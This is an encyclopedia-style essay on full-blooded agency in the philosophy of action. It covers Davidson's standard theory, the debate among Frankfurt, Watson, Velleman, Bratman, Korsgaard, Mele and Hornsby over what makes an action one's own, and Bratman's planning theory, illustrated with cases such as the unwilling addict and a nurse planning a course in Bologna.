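# Full-Blooded Agency: What It Is, What It Requires, and Who or What Can Have It

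## What is full-blooded agency?

Philosophers use "full-blooded agency" to mean the kind of agency typical of adult human beings. Agency in general is the capacity to do things rather than merely have things happen to you, and philosophers attribute some form of it to cats, companies and, on the most generous accounts, bacteria. Full-blooded agency requires far more. Someone who has it can carry out a plan over years, usually knows what she is doing and why, can give her reasons when asked, and can have duties and rights. Much of the interest in it comes from the things that seem to depend on it, such as blame, consent and the status of a person.

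### Doing and happening

A gust of wind knocks a man over, and his nose starts to bleed. He gets up and crosses the street to buy tissues. The fall and the nosebleed happen to him, whereas getting up and crossing the street are things he does. Luca Ferrero (2022), in *An Introduction to the Philosophy of Agency*, starts from everyday contrasts like these and thinks people can usually draw them easily. Some cases are harder to classify, such as a sneeze, a child's laughter at a clown, or a compulsive act. In his view, this is because they have some features of clear doings but lack others.

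An earlier survey, Ferrero's *Action* (2008), analyzes two such cases. A woman can intentionally take a sleeping pill, but the sleep then happens to her, and she controls only the condition that brings it on. She may also intentionally hold back a sneeze for a moment, but the sneeze itself is not intentional, since she does not normally start it and often cannot stop it.

Where something falls in this division affects how we should respond to it. Anyone who dodges a chasing dog as if it were a flying ball has mistaken what kind of thing it is. The dog may have a reason for the chase, Ferrero grants, but it doesn't grasp that reason as a reason, so it would be pointless to ask the dog for a justification and unfair to blame it for lacking one. A man who chases a stranger down the street, by contrast, owes a justification. If he has none, he ought to stop, and if it is too late to stop, others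 may hold him accountable for what he did.

Agency is a capacity, so a being can have it without using it, as people under anaesthetic do. The word "agent" can mean either a kind of being or a role that such a being plays at a given moment. If someone grabs a woman's arm and lifts it, she is still an agent in the first sense, but she is not the agent of that movement. Playing the role does not always take effort. A sailor who lets the wind carry the boat is exercising agency while he watches, ready to correct its course. Ferrero uses cases like this to argue against the habit of picturing action as a push that sets an inert body moving.

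### Weak and strong "intentional"

Philosophers usually pick out the central cases of doing with the word "intentional", which has a weak and a strong reading. On the weak reading, intentional behaviour is behaviour that aims at a goal, perhaps with the further condition that the agent mentally represents it. The agent tries to get round obstacles, does not give up at the first interference, and stops once she has achieved the goal. But a physical system that settles back into equilibrium after a disturbance can look persistent too, and few people want to say that it has a purpose.

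On the strong reading, acting intentionally requires the agent to understand her goals as goals, to have a special kind of knowledge of what she is doing, to be able to plan, and to be willing to give and ask for reasons. In *Intentional agency*, Lilian O'Brien (2019) illustrates the difference between the two readings with two cases. A hungry cat stalks a pigeon, notices a large dog, and retreats. A hungry child reaches for an apple, sees her friend frown, and stops, because she thinks that the apple is her friend's and that taking it would be wrong. The two episodes look alike from outside, but the child treats a fact as a reason against what she was doing, sees that she has more than one option, and regards herself as open to criticism. O'Brien stipulates that the cat does none of this. The example shows that behaviour can be flexible, sensitive to information and directed at a goal without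 the agent recognising any reason as a reason, but it isn't evidence about what real cats can think.

O'Brien would still call both of them intentional agents, and would treat those that can recognise reasons as a sub-class. Ferrero accepts both uses of the word, as long as writers make clear which they mean. This clarity matters because an argument that a creature acts intentionally in the weak sense does not settle whether it is a full-blooded agent.

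### The standard theory of action

Ludwig Wittgenstein asked what is left over if we subtract the fact that someone's arm goes up from the fact that they raise it. Most later work builds on or attacks Donald Davidson's answer in "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963). Philosophers now call the view that grew out of that answer the standard theory, or standard story, of action.

A woman walks into a dark room and flips the switch. She wants to light the room and believes that flipping the switch will light it. In Davidson's account, this desire and belief cause her movement, and their contents make it intelligible by showing why flipping the switch seemed worthwhile to her. An intentional action, on this account, is behaviour that the agent's own mental states both cause and make intelligible.

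The claim about causes was the controversial half. Elizabeth Anscombe, whose book *Intention* (1957) is the other founding text of the field, agreed that intentional actions are those for which one can ask the agent "Why?" and expect a reason, but denied that reasons are causes in the ordinary sense. Davidson argued against such views by pointing to people who have more reasons than they act on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* illustrates his argument with Larry, who goes to the barber. Larry wants a haircut and a bottle of cream soda, and believes he can get both there. Either desire, with its matching belief, would make sense of the trip, yet he goes only for the haircut. According to Davidson, this is because the desire for a haircut caused him to go and the desire for soda did not.

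Some opponents reply that we can draw the same distinction from facts about what the agent would have done. If Mary would have eaten her asparagus even if it had tasted bad, but not if it had been unhealthy, then she ate it for her health, and they see no need to explain this by a causal relation between mental states and movements. This is a serious reply, but the causal framework remains by far the most widely accepted, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency*.

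The switch also shows how a person can do something without meaning to. Suppose a burglar is in the house and the light alerts him. The woman flipped the switch, lit the room and alerted the burglar, and for Davidson these are three descriptions of a single event. It is intentional under the first two and unintentional under the third. Alerting the burglar is still something she did, because the event is intentional under at least one description, which is what makes it an action.

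Later versions of the theory put an intention between the desire and the movement. A man may want clean teeth and believe that only a dentist can provide them, yet still not go for years. He also needs to form an intention to go, and Davidson himself came to accept that such an intention does not reduce to desires and beliefs.

In a deviant causal chain, the right mental states cause the right movement, but in a way that prevents the movement from being an intentional action. In Davidson's example, a climber wants to be rid of the weight and danger of holding another man on a rope, and he knows that loosening his grip would achieve this. The thought unnerves him so much that his grip loosens.

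So the mental states must cause the movement "in the right way", and many philosophers doubt that anyone can say what the right way is in purely causal terms. Davidson did not think he had offered a full analysis of action, though readers often take him to have done so. In the introduction to his collected papers, *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001), he concedes that his request for an analysis of agency "goes unanswered", and that he was too optimistic in an early footnote about finding sufficient conditions for intentional action.

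### How the expression arose

If someone solved the problem of deviance, the theory would distinguish flipping a switch from a twitch of the hand. It would also treat an addict who injects heroin while wishing she could resist as performing an ordinary intentional action, because she wants the drug, believes the needle will deliver it, and acts accordingly. Several philosophers felt that this case lacked something present when a person acts wholeheartedly, and talk of "full" agency grew out of their attempts to identify what was missing.

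Harry Frankfurt laid the groundwork in 1971 by arguing that persons differ from other agents in caring about which of their desires move them. David Velleman's "What Happens When Someone Acts?" (1992) then argued that the standard story of action captures at best a defective sort of action, and leaves out what he calls "human action par excellence", in which the agent herself takes part. Jennifer Hornsby's *Agency and Alienation* (2004) recounts his defective cases, which include an addict, a person who has lost motivation through depression, and someone who says afterwards that it was his resentment speaking, not him. Velleman wanted to add to the standard story, but Hornsby thinks it should be rejected.

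Michael Bratman wrote of "full-blown agency" in papers from 2000 and 2001 and tied it to how people govern themselves over time. His *Reflection, Planning, and Temporally Extended Agency* (2000) opens with the idea that human adults are purposive agents who also reflect on their motives, form plans and policies in advance, and see themselves as persisting through the activities they begin, develop and complete. This idea recurs in nearly everything written on the subject since.

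The 2007 version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on action uses the phrase "'full-blooded' human agency" for the topic that Frankfurt, Velleman and Bratman shared. A year later, in a draft of his survey, Ferrero called "full-blooded intentional agency" the main interest of the field. In his paradigm case, the agent is aware of what she is doing and why, acts on explicit deliberation, and sees her conduct as up to her and not as the work of alien forces. He did not mean all of these features as requirements. A few pages later, he allowed that an intentional action need not follow explicit deliberation, so long as it is the sort of thing people deliberate about, and that it may even unfold automatically, up to a point.

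By 2022 the phrase had become an established term. Ferrero, who edited the 42-chapter *Routledge Handbook of Philosophy of Agency*, adopted "full-blooded agency" in his introduction as the volume's label for human agency.

When the wording changed, so did the subject. Velleman's phrase applies to particular actions, and an adult human being may perform many actions in a day that fall short of it. Ferrero's later phrase applies to a capacity, which the same adult keeps even while she scratches her ear without noticing. Discussions of full-blooded agency also sometimes blur what is typical of human beings with what they manage at their best. In *Bounded Agency*, Elijah Millgram (2019) complains that recent work has mostly tried to describe an ideal agent, one who is "always and one-hundred-percent an agent", and has presumed that the patchier agency of real people makes sense only by reference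 to that ideal. The complaint seems fair against talk of action *par excellence*. It has less force against a description of what adults can ordinarily do, provided that the description doesn't in fact describe an ideal.

Not everyone agrees that reflective, reason-giving action is the highest kind. Some readers of the *Daode Jing* and the *Zhuangzi*, two classical Daoist texts, find in them an ideal of acting without effort or deliberation. In the *Zhuangzi*, the butcher Ding cuts up an ox superbly because he has stopped thinking about what he is doing. "Full-blooded" is therefore safer as a label for a rich combination of abilities than for the best way to act.

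### Ferrero's nine features

Ferrero takes it for granted that human agency is purposive, and then lists what else it exhibits. In plain words:

1. Human pursuits and ends have a complex structure, mostly because people plan. They fit long-term plans together, and they aim at things that nobody could pursue, or even conceive of, without the ability to plan.
2. People have a privileged position with respect to their own intentional conduct. They have a distinctive kind of knowledge of what they are doing and why.
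3. People expect one another to have reasons that justify and make sense of their conduct, and to produce them on request. They are also disposed to change what they are doing when the reasons turn out not to support it.
4. People hold one another responsible for what they do intentionally and for what comes of it, whether in private life, in law or in morality. Notions such as consent, coercion, innocence and guilt have their natural home here.
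5. Only full-blooded agents can be genuine and full bearers of duties, obligations, rights and responsibilities. Full-blooded agency is therefore a precondition of being a person, morally or legally.
6. The traditional questions about freedom and free will seem appropriate only when agents of this kind are in view.
7. So do questions about identification (the relation in which an agent stands to a motive that counts as her own), and about self-governance, authenticity and autonomy.
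8. This agency has a distinctive social form. That includes doing things together, but Ferrero also means that sociality is part of what it is to explain, justify and answer for conduct.
9. People can reflect critically. At a minimum they have the language and concepts to state their goals and reasons and to understand what goals and reasons are, and they can question their ends as well as their means.

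The items are of different types. Planning, self-knowledge and critical reflection are abilities. The fifth item is a strong claim about what depends on full-blooded agency, and anyone who thinks that a newborn child has rights in the full sense will want to hear the argument for it. The sixth and seventh concern which questions it makes sense to ask about an agent, whatever the answers, so someone who denies that human beings have free will can still accept the sixth. The unwilling addict satisfies the seventh, because it makes sense to ask whether her craving is really hers, which one could hardly ask about a moth drawn to a lamp. She is therefore a full-blooded agent by the 2022 list, even though her injecting the drug is the kind of action Velleman had in mind as falling short of full-blooded agency.

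Ferrero connects some of the items. He bases responsibility on the practice of asking for reasons, and he says that critical reflection either accompanies each of the other features or makes it possible, partly constitutes it or enhances it. This claim is loose and covers relations as different as regular co-occurrence and logical dependence.

He is just as cautious about agency itself, which he declines to define. Calling it "the capacity to act" explains nothing, since acting is what needs explaining. "The capacity to make things happen" is too broad, since the sun makes skin burn and vinegar makes milk curdle. Ferrero accepts such formulas as placeholders while the investigation continues, and he points out that the handbook has no chapter called "What is agency?". The nine features are provisional too. They describe a combination found in normally developed human adults, which does not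 settle whether a being with seven of the nine, or with all of them to a low degree, would still count. Whether a feature is necessary has to be argued separately for each one.

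## What makes an action the agent's own?

On the standard theory, a desire and a belief cause the woman's hand to flip the switch, but the woman herself has no obvious part in this. She seems to be, in Ferrero's phrase, a "mere passive arena" for the process. Philosophers call this the disappearing agent objection.

Roderick Chisholm held that the agent herself, rather than any event inside her, causes the action. According to a lecturer at Pomona College, Frankfurt objected that a rabbit could have the same power, and that nobody cares about being able to interrupt the natural order of causes. Velleman also avoids appealing to a special kind of cause. He accepts that mental states cause actions, and asks which of them must be involved before we can say that the agent is involved too.

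One of his examples is a man who meets an old friend to settle a minor disagreement. The friend's offhand remarks irritate him, his replies get sharper, and they part in anger. Later he realises that weeks of grievances had already led him to resolve to end the friendship, and that this resolve had made his replies sharper. He may feel that it was his resentment speaking, not him. Yet the standard theory seems to fit, since he wanted to break with his friend, he had beliefs about what would do it, and these states caused what he said. He even had an intention, so adding intentions to the theory does not solve the problem.

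According to Nadeem Hussain, Velleman's main concern is that the standard model cannot show how people form intentions under the influence of reasons. For Velleman, a person can act for a reason only if she has grasped the consideration that would justify the action. The man with the grudge had not considered whether anything justified ending the friendship.

### Frankfurt's hierarchy of desires

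Frankfurt's 1971 article, "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person", started from a different question, namely what a person is. P. F. Strawson had defined a person as an individual with both consciousness and bodily characteristics. Frankfurt objected, as McDonald recounts, that many animals fit this definition. Animals also have desires and make choices, and some of them may even deliberate. What seemed to him peculiar to human beings was the ability to want to have, or not to have, particular desires. His terms build on one another:

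- A first-order desire is a desire to do something.
- A person's will is the first-order desire that actually moves her to act.
- A second-order desire is a desire to have a certain first-order desire.
- A second-order volition is a desire that a certain first-order desire be one's will.

Frankfurt distinguishes second-order desires from second-order volitions with the case of a doctor who treats addicts and wants to feel their craving in order to understand it, but has no wish to take the drug. The doctor wants to have the desire without wanting it to move him to act, so he has a second-order desire but no second-order volition. Frankfurt thinks that only second-order volitions are essential to being a person. He calls a creature that has first-order desires but no second-order volitions a "wanton", and he puts all non-human animals, young children and some adults in this class. A wanton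 may reason very well about how to get what it wants. It may also have conflicting desires, but it does not care which of them moves it to act.

In a later lecture, Frankfurt (2005) described the mental step that makes such volitions possible. People can be caught up in what is going on in their minds and at the same time detach themselves from it and observe it. They can then approve or disapprove of the feelings they notice. He thought that probably only humans can do this.

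Frankfurt illustrates the theory with three drug addicts. The wanton addict never considers whether he wants his craving to move him. The unwilling addict wants it not to, but it moves her anyway, so Frankfurt thinks she can meaningfully say that the force behind her action is not her own. The willing addict is delighted with his addiction. His will is not free, since the craving would move him regardless, but Frankfurt says he still takes the drug "freely and of his own free will". Comparing the unwilling and willing addicts is useful because, as Sripada (2017) points out in *Frankfurt's Unwilling and Willing Addicts*, neither has control over taking the drug, and they differ only in whether taking it expresses who they are. Frankfurt holds that the unwilling addict is not morally responsible for what she does.

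On this first version of the theory, you identify with the desire that moves you when you want it to move you, which Frankfurt calls having a second-order volition. He did not require this of every agent. When a pupil widens in the dark, a local mechanism guides the change, but a stalking cat guides its own movements as a whole animal. Frankfurt thinks the intentional behaviour of animals and small children requires only this second kind of guidance. Only a reflective being can guide its behaviour as a whole and still be estranged from what it is doing.

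### Watson's question

In "Free Agency" (1975), Gary Watson asked what gives a second-order volition any special connection with the agent. It is one more desire, and being about another desire does not make it more her own. A person could be a wanton about her second-order volitions, having them without caring whether they prevail. If a third-order desire has to endorse them, the same question arises about that desire, and so on without end.

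Frankfurt anticipated the regress and argued that a person can stop it by committing herself decisively to one of her first-order desires, after which no further question arises. Watson thought this was arbitrary, since it simply declares that the ascent to higher orders must stop. Peeters reports in *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction* that Frankfurt later agreed that his talk of decisive commitment had been "terribly obscure".

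Watson proposed replacing higher-order desires with values. He held that a person's standpoint consists of her judgements about what is worth doing or having, and that a desire that conflicts with them can be alien to her however strong it is. Velleman replied that people can be alienated from their values too. Someone raised in a strict household may still judge idleness shameful long after she has come to see that judgement as her parents' rather than her own.

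Frankfurt's second attempt relied on what he called satisfaction. A person identifies with a first-order desire when she has a second-order desire that it should move her and is satisfied with that second-order desire, meaning she has no active interest in changing it. Satisfaction is the absence of any pressure for change in her psychology as a whole. It is not a further attitude, because if it were, someone could ask whether she identifies with it.

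But pressure for change can be absent for bad reasons. Suppose a man in a long depression wants his desire to stay in bed to determine what he does each morning, and has no interest in wanting anything else. He meets Frankfurt's condition, but perhaps only because he lacks the energy to object, and he might disown these desires if the depression lifted. Velleman and Bratman both raise this objection, and boredom or laziness could have the same effect as depression. If satisfaction is only the absence of pressure for change, apathy can produce it, but if Frankfurt adds some positive endorsement to exclude apathy, he faces Watson's question again.

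### Velleman: a motive that nobody can disown

Velleman concluded that the regress stops only at a motive the agent cannot step back from. She might reject any motive she can review in deliberation, so such a motive cannot explain what identification is. Because the agent conducts the review, the motive that plays her role must be the one that drives the reviewing. Velleman thinks this is the desire to act in accordance with reasons.

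The desire to act in accordance with reasons works by adding its force to desires the agent already has. A woman coming home to a dark room may want to turn on the light, sit down, and ring her sister. She considers what it would make sense to do and concludes that flipping the switch makes the most sense. Her desire to act in accordance with reasons then reinforces her desire for light. If she had flipped the switch on impulse, her desire for light would have moved her without this reinforcement. Velleman claims that when she deliberates, she makes a contribution of her own, which consists in the reinforcement this desire provides.

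An agent could reject the desire to act for reasons only by asking whether she has reason to keep it, and asking that would already be acting on the desire. She can stop assessing her motives altogether, but then she stops being a rational agent, at least while that lasts.

In *Discussion on the Possibility of Practical Reason*, a reply to critics, Velleman explains that he borrows the phrase "making sense" from theoretical reasoning, where something makes sense to a person if she can explain it. If he simply meant "being justified", the theory would be circular. His definition fits the quarrel between the friends well. The man could not have explained his tone of voice while he was using it, so the desire to do what makes sense to him cannot have motivated it. Frankfurt's hierarchy is less helpful here, because the man had no higher-order attitude, for or against, towards a resolve that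 he didn't know he had.

The same definition has trouble with addiction. An addict who understands her condition can explain why she is about to inject, and could have predicted it that morning. If intelligibility to herself is what counts, it is not obvious why her desire for it should strengthen her wish to resist. Velleman can say that, given everything else she cares about, giving in is less intelligible to her than resisting would be, but this seems doubtful for someone who has given in every day for years.

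A lecturer at the University of Notre Dame also argues that Velleman conflates two desires. One is the desire to act for some reason or other. Nobody can lose it without ceasing to be an agent, but it doesn't help an agent choose between motives when there is a reason on each side. The other is the desire to act for the best reasons, which could settle such a choice, but people can lose it and still be agents. Velleman needs a single desire that can settle these choices and that no agent can lose.

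### Bratman: policies that hold a life together

Bratman agrees with Velleman that the standard theory does not explain how people govern themselves, but he doesn't think an explanation requires a motive that nobody can disown. He appeals instead to "self-governing policies", which resemble intentions but are general. Such a policy settles which of her desires a person will treat as giving her reasons when she deliberates. For example, a manager may decide never to count her wish to get even with a colleague when she makes decisions about his work. She may keep feeling the wish for years, but she does not treat it as a reason to do anything.

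Bratman still has to explain why such a policy speaks for her when a mere desire does not. His answer draws on John Locke's view of personal identity, on which someone remains the same person over time through links between her earlier and later states of mind. Policies supply many of these links. If the manager adopted hers at thirty and still reasons by it at forty, it helps make her one continuing agent over those ten years. A policy therefore gets its authority from its role in her life over time, and its place in a hierarchy of desires is secondary. Bratman concedes that an attitude could in principle speak for the agent without being higher-order, although he thinks self-government tends to produce a hierarchy.

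Bratman can also say what a particular person stands for, because policies differ from one person to the next. Velleman's theory leaves out these differences because it appeals to a desire to act in accordance with reasons, which is the same in every agent.

An addiction can also give a life continuity. Ten years of craving bring habits, routes through the city and a circle of acquaintances that connect the addict's past with her present at least as firmly as most policies do. Bratman can answer that continuity is only half of his condition, since the attitude must also guide her thinking about what counts as a reason, and a craving does not do that. A harder case is a son who has put the family firm first for decades, as a matter of policy, and has come to resent it. Bratman allows that people can re-examine their policies, but while the son is re-examining this one, it is unclear which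 of his attitudes represent his own standpoint. If his other policies do, he may have doubts about those too. Velleman would at least have an answer, since on his theory the desire to act in accordance with reasons drives the whole examination.

### Korsgaard: the agent as the product of choice

According to the theories so far, an action is the agent's own if she was moved by something in her mind that was already hers before she chose. In *Self-Constitution* (2009), Christine Korsgaard agrees that an action must come from the agent as a whole and not from some force at work in her. But she thinks a person makes herself into such a whole by choosing, so the agent does not exist as a unified author before the action.

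Korsgaard starts from self-consciousness. An animal responds by instinct to whatever attracts or repels it. A human being is aware of the attraction as something going on in her, and this awareness gives her what Korsgaard calls reflective distance from it. Her hunger is then a proposal to eat, which she has to accept or reject. To decide, she needs a principle about when hunger is a reason to eat, and she has to choose that principle herself. A self-conscious being can be at odds with herself, so she has to achieve through her choices the unity that an animal has by nature. Korsgaard calls the individual identity that a person builds up in this way her practical identity.

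Korsgaard's idea that a person creates herself by choosing seems impossible, since she would have to exist already in order to choose. Korsgaard replies that self-constitution is a continuing activity, much as an organism keeps itself alive by eating without having existed beforehand to create itself. Bad or irrational action raises another difficulty. If every action is the work of a unified agent, a man who acts against his own better judgement seems too divided to have acted at all, and he could offer this as an excuse. Korsgaard therefore treats unity as a matter of degree, so that he does act but constitutes himself badly in doing so. This leaves it unclear how unified a person must be for an action to count as hers.

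### Was the agent ever missing?

Alfred Mele, who defends the standard theory, argued in 2003 that the search was misguided. Desires don't deliberate, decide or act as agents do, he argued, so a desire cannot be the agent, and saying that it plays the agent's role is at best a metaphor. Velleman partly avoids this objection because he claims only that the desire does the agent's work "functionally speaking", in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's words.

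Mele's other argument is harder to answer. Someone who acts on a motive she doesn't identify with is naturally described as taking part in a defective way, and we need not conclude that she takes no part. The man in the quarrel picked his words, raised his voice and left. He did not know what was driving him, which is a serious defect, but he still ended the friendship himself. Mele adds that the standard theory was meant to explain intentional action, not autonomous or wholehearted action. Leaving these out is therefore not a failure, and someone may still try to extend the theory to cover them.

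Hornsby agrees with Mele that an agent is simply a human being who acts, and that no single state of mind corresponds to action *par excellence*, but she rejects the standard theory. In *Agency and Alienation* she traces how philosophers arrived at it from a harmless explanation, such as that a woman flipped the switch because she wanted light and thought the switch would provide it. Philosophers then treat her wanting and thinking as items inside her that caused what she did, and redescribe what she did as the movement of a part of her body. The resulting account leaves out the woman and includes only one event or state producing another.

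Hornsby holds that an action is someone's doing something intentionally, so identifying an action normally means identifying an agent too. If a philosopher begins with a stream of events in which nobody does anything, adding another mental state will not introduce a person. Hornsby criticizes Velleman for treating the standard theory as adequate for addicts and depressed people, and as failing only when an agent is fully involved. If the theory leaves out the agent, it leaves out the depressed agent as well. We understand a depressed person as someone who lacks or fails to use certain capacities, which presupposes that she is an agent.

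On Hornsby's own account, a person raises her arm when she tries to raise it, in trying exercises her capacity to raise it at will, and the arm goes up because she tries. The capacity condition excludes cases in which a neuroscientist intervenes between the attempt and the movement and makes the arm rise himself. Hornsby admits that the account is circular, since it explains raising an arm by the capacity to raise one. Velleman wanted to know how states and events could add up to a person's doing something, and Hornsby answers that they cannot. She imagines someone who learns everything about the nerve impulses behind a rising arm, from a description that never mentions the organism they occur in. This student would understand how the arm comes to rise but could still be puzzled about what it is for a person to raise it. The example is persuasive as a point about explanation, but anyone who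 thinks that facts about persons must somehow rest on facts about nerves will still want to know how, a demand Hornsby regards as a mistake.

Hornsby grants that people can be alienated from what they do. She suggests thinking of agency as a matter of degree, with an imaginary agent at the top who has complete self-control, acts on her values, reasons well and always acts wholeheartedly. An addict falls short of this ideal, and so does a woman who puts on her coat, leaves the office and buys an evening paper before catching the bus. But nothing is wrong with the woman's agency, because buying a newspaper doesn't call for much deliberation or the expression of deeply held values. Hornsby thinks people have reason to want the ideal agent's capacities available for when they need them.

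### The unwilling addict under each theory

All of these theories apply to the addict who injects heroin while wishing she could resist. The entries for Watson, Bratman and Korsgaard below are inferences from their theories.

| View | What happens when she injects | What the verdict depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Standard theory | She performs an ordinary intentional action | A desire and a belief cause her movements in the right way |
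| Frankfurt | A desire moves her against her will | She wants the craving not to be what moves her |
| Watson | A desire that is not fully hers moves her | She judges that taking the drug is not worth it |
| Velleman | She acts, but without the involvement that marks full human action | The desire to act in accordance with reasons does not back the craving |
| Bratman | She fails to govern herself | She has a policy of not treating the craving as a reason |
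| Korsgaard | She acts and constitutes herself badly, or, if the craving leaves her no choice, a force in her produces the movement | Whether she can still accept or refuse what the craving proposes |
| Mele | She takes part in a defective way | She is a human being who acts intentionally |
| Hornsby | She acts on a motive of her own that she disapproves of, and her agency is less than full-blooded | An explanation in terms of her psychology applies to her |

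Theories that agree about the original case can differ when its details change slightly. If she first wished to resist the craving this morning, her new second-order volition is enough to make the craving alien to her on Frankfurt's theory. But she has had no time to form a policy, so it is unclear what Bratman's theory implies. If instead she wants the craving to move her and is glad when it does, but judges a life on heroin worthless, the craving is her own on Frankfurt's theory but not on Watson's.

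Frankfurt's version of the case also leaves out most of what an addict does. She has to find the money, reach her dealer, get home and prepare the needle, and she adjusts her plans when something goes wrong. This is skilled, purposive conduct, and Mele and Hornsby seem right at least that she takes part in it. The theories of Frankfurt, Watson and Bratman lose little if we read them as accounts of which motives a person endorses, but Velleman's loses more, because he meant it to explain what it is for a person to take part in her action. Hornsby contrasts the addict with people who have anarchic hand syndrome, a rare condition that follows certain brain injuries, in which a hand moves against its owner's will. None of the owner's desires or beliefs explains what the hand does, so it is natural to say that the person did not do it.

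## What structure must an agent's pursuits have?

Structural complexity, the first item on Ferrero's list, requires much more than taking means to an end. Even the unwilling addict does that when raising the money and preparing the needle. Take a student who reads a chapter on the kidney to pass an exam in May. She wants to pass so that she can qualify as a doctor, and to qualify so that she can take over her aunt's practice in eight years. Each end serves a larger one, and she has to fit them all round one another and the rest of her life. If her brother is getting married the weekend before the exam, she has to start revising earlier.

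Only someone who can plan could aim to take over a practice in eight years, or to keep a promise to a dying friend to see his children through school.

Ferrero (2022), in *Agency and time*, distinguishes unified activities from merely continuous ones. In a continuous activity, the agent chooses each step in response to whatever is close at hand. In a unified activity, she takes each step because of its place in a whole that she has in view. Someone can make a heap by adding one stone after another, but a builder has to lay a house's foundations where the walls will go. Length alone doesn't give a pursuit this unified structure. For example, a man who turns up each morning for forty years at whatever job he happens to have works all his life without pursuing a career.

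Ferrero argues that humans need unified activity because they can't act directly at a distance in time. Someone who wants a house next year can only do some things now and rely on herself to do more later, when she may want something else. She could guard against a change of mind by betting a friend that she will finish, but in the standard case she carries on because she still sees the point of the project.

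### Goals with and without a finish

A telic goal (from the Greek *telos*, "end") is finished when the agent reaches it. A man who is building a house has not yet built it and may never do so. Once the house is built, it would be odd for him to keep building. An atelic goal has no such finishing point. Someone who is strolling has already strolled, and can stop at any moment without leaving the stroll incomplete. Staying healthy is also atelic, but it takes more work because illness and age keep disturbing a person's health. She succeeds each time she corrects for them.

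The distinction between telic and atelic pursuits is different from the distinction between unified and merely continuous ones. Building a house is telic and unified, and strolling is atelic and merely continuous, but Ferrero shows that a pursuit can be both atelic and unified. The example is a *perpetuum mobile*, a piece of music that could go on indefinitely. The player needs the whole of each phrase in view to bring it to its close, but the playing itself has no goal at which it is complete. Much of what people care about is like this. Staying healthy for decades, for example, has no end point, though it involves check-ups, diets and training programmes that do.

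Kieran Setiya argued in 2014 that a life built mainly around telic goals has an inherent flaw, because achieving such a goal ends the pursuit that gave the person direction. He thinks this explains some mid-life crises, and he recommends more atelic activities. If he is right, a life can be very well planned and still go badly because of its structure.

### Bratman's planning theory

Bratman gave the most influential account of planning in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987). Suppose Ruth, a nurse, has €3,000 in savings, no other money to spare before July, and three free weeks in June. A language course in Bologna appeals to her as much as one in Lisbon. On 10 January she decides on Bologna.

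Ruth wanted the two courses equally, and her decision settles which one she will take. She now has an intention, which Bratman, like Davidson in his later work, does not reduce to desires and beliefs. Part of Bratman's argument is that in cases like hers, the strength of the agent's desires cannot explain why she now treats one course as the thing she is going to do.

Her plan is partial. She has settled where she will be in June but not how she will travel or where she will sleep, and she can leave these details until she knows more. Her intention also gives her problems to solve, such as how to pay the fee and get to Italy. As she solves them, she fills in the plan with smaller plans.

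She also uses the plan to filter later options. On 5 February her manager offers her well-paid extra shifts in June. If Ruth merely wanted to go to Bologna, she would have to weigh the shifts against the course. Because she intends to go, she rules them out as incompatible with her plan. Finally, her intention controls what she does. If nothing intervenes and she doesn't change her mind, she gets on the train when the time comes.

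According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009), this capacity lets people decide in advance for moments when they will have no time to think or will think badly. It also lets them take on long projects that depend on what they do later, and coordinate with others, as when Ruth's manager draws up the June rota without her.

### Four norms and one budget

Bratman thinks that planners get these benefits only if their intentions meet certain norms, which do not apply to desires. As rules, they run roughly as follows:

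- Means-end coherence: if you intend an end, and believe that you will achieve it only if you now intend a certain means, then intend the means or give up the end.
- Consistency with belief: do not intend anything that you could not do if your beliefs are true.
- Agglomeration: if it is rational for you to intend one thing and rational for you to intend another, it should be rational for you to intend both together.
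- Stability: do not reopen a question you have settled unless something gives you good reason to.

Ruth's course costs €1,400, which she must pay by 1 March. She expects to spend €800 on a room and €200 on trains. The trip will therefore take €2,400 of her €3,000.

In January she has not decided how to pay, which is not a fault because she has plenty of time. But suppose that on the evening of 1 March she still intends to go, knows that the school will give away her place at midnight unless she pays, and does not intend to pay. She then violates means-end coherence. She can restore it either by paying or by giving up her plan to go to Bologna.

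If the hospital tells her in April that it cannot release her in June, and she believes it, she can no longer rationally intend to go, though she may still wish she could. The norm does not require her to be confident that she will succeed. Bratman (1984), in *Two Faces of Intention*, describes a cyclist who intends to stop at a bookshop on the way home but knows he is absent-minded and may well ride past. His intention satisfies the norm as long as he does not believe that he won't stop. Whether intending to act involves believing that one will is a separate dispute.

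Suppose that Ruth also intends to buy a €500 mattress and have €300 of dental work done before July. She can afford the trip and the mattress (€2,900), the trip and the dental work (€2,700), or the mattress and the dental work (€800), but all three cost €3,200. If she compared her intentions only in pairs, she would find nothing wrong. Agglomeration requires her to treat them as parts of one plan, and that plan is inconsistent with what she believes about her savings.

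On 20 February a friend comes back from Lisbon with photographs, and Ruth is tempted by the other course. She has learned nothing new and has not yet paid for anything, so stability requires her not to reconsider. After 1 March she would have another reason to stick to Bologna, because she would lose the fee by switching. Bratman calls this snowballing. It differs from stability, which applies even when she would lose nothing by switching. But if her father fell seriously ill, refusing to reconsider would be a fault.

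### Aiming without intending

Bratman uses the consistency norm to argue that people can aim at something, and even achieve it intentionally, without intending it. He is arguing against what he calls the Simple View, which holds that anyone who does something intentionally must intend to do it.

Bratman first imagines a man playing a video game in which he guides a missile towards a target. The game is hard and the man doubts that he will succeed, but he hits the target through skill, so he hits it intentionally. Bratman then supposes that the man is ambidextrous and plays two such games at once, one with each hand. He hits target 1 and misses target 2. He was trying equally hard at both, so if he intended to hit either, he intended to hit both.

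In the last version, he knows that the games are linked so that the machines shut down if he is about to hit both targets at once. He gets a reward for hitting either. Since each is difficult to hit, it makes sense for him to try for both and risk a shutdown. Again he hits target 1 through skill, and so intentionally. On the Simple View, he therefore intends to hit it, and by symmetry he intends to hit target 2 as well. But he knows that he cannot hit both, so these intentions would be irrational, even though his strategy is not. Bratman concludes that the Simple View is false.

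A defender of the Simple View might say that all the player intentionally did was hit one of the two targets, and that he could consistently have intended this. Bratman replies that, unlike someone firing a single shot toward both targets, the player guided one hand by the sight of target 1 throughout and stopped because he saw that he had hit it. Another defence grants that the player's intentions were inconsistent but holds that the reward justified them. Bratman answers that the player needed only to try to hit each target, and that he could consistently intend both attempts.

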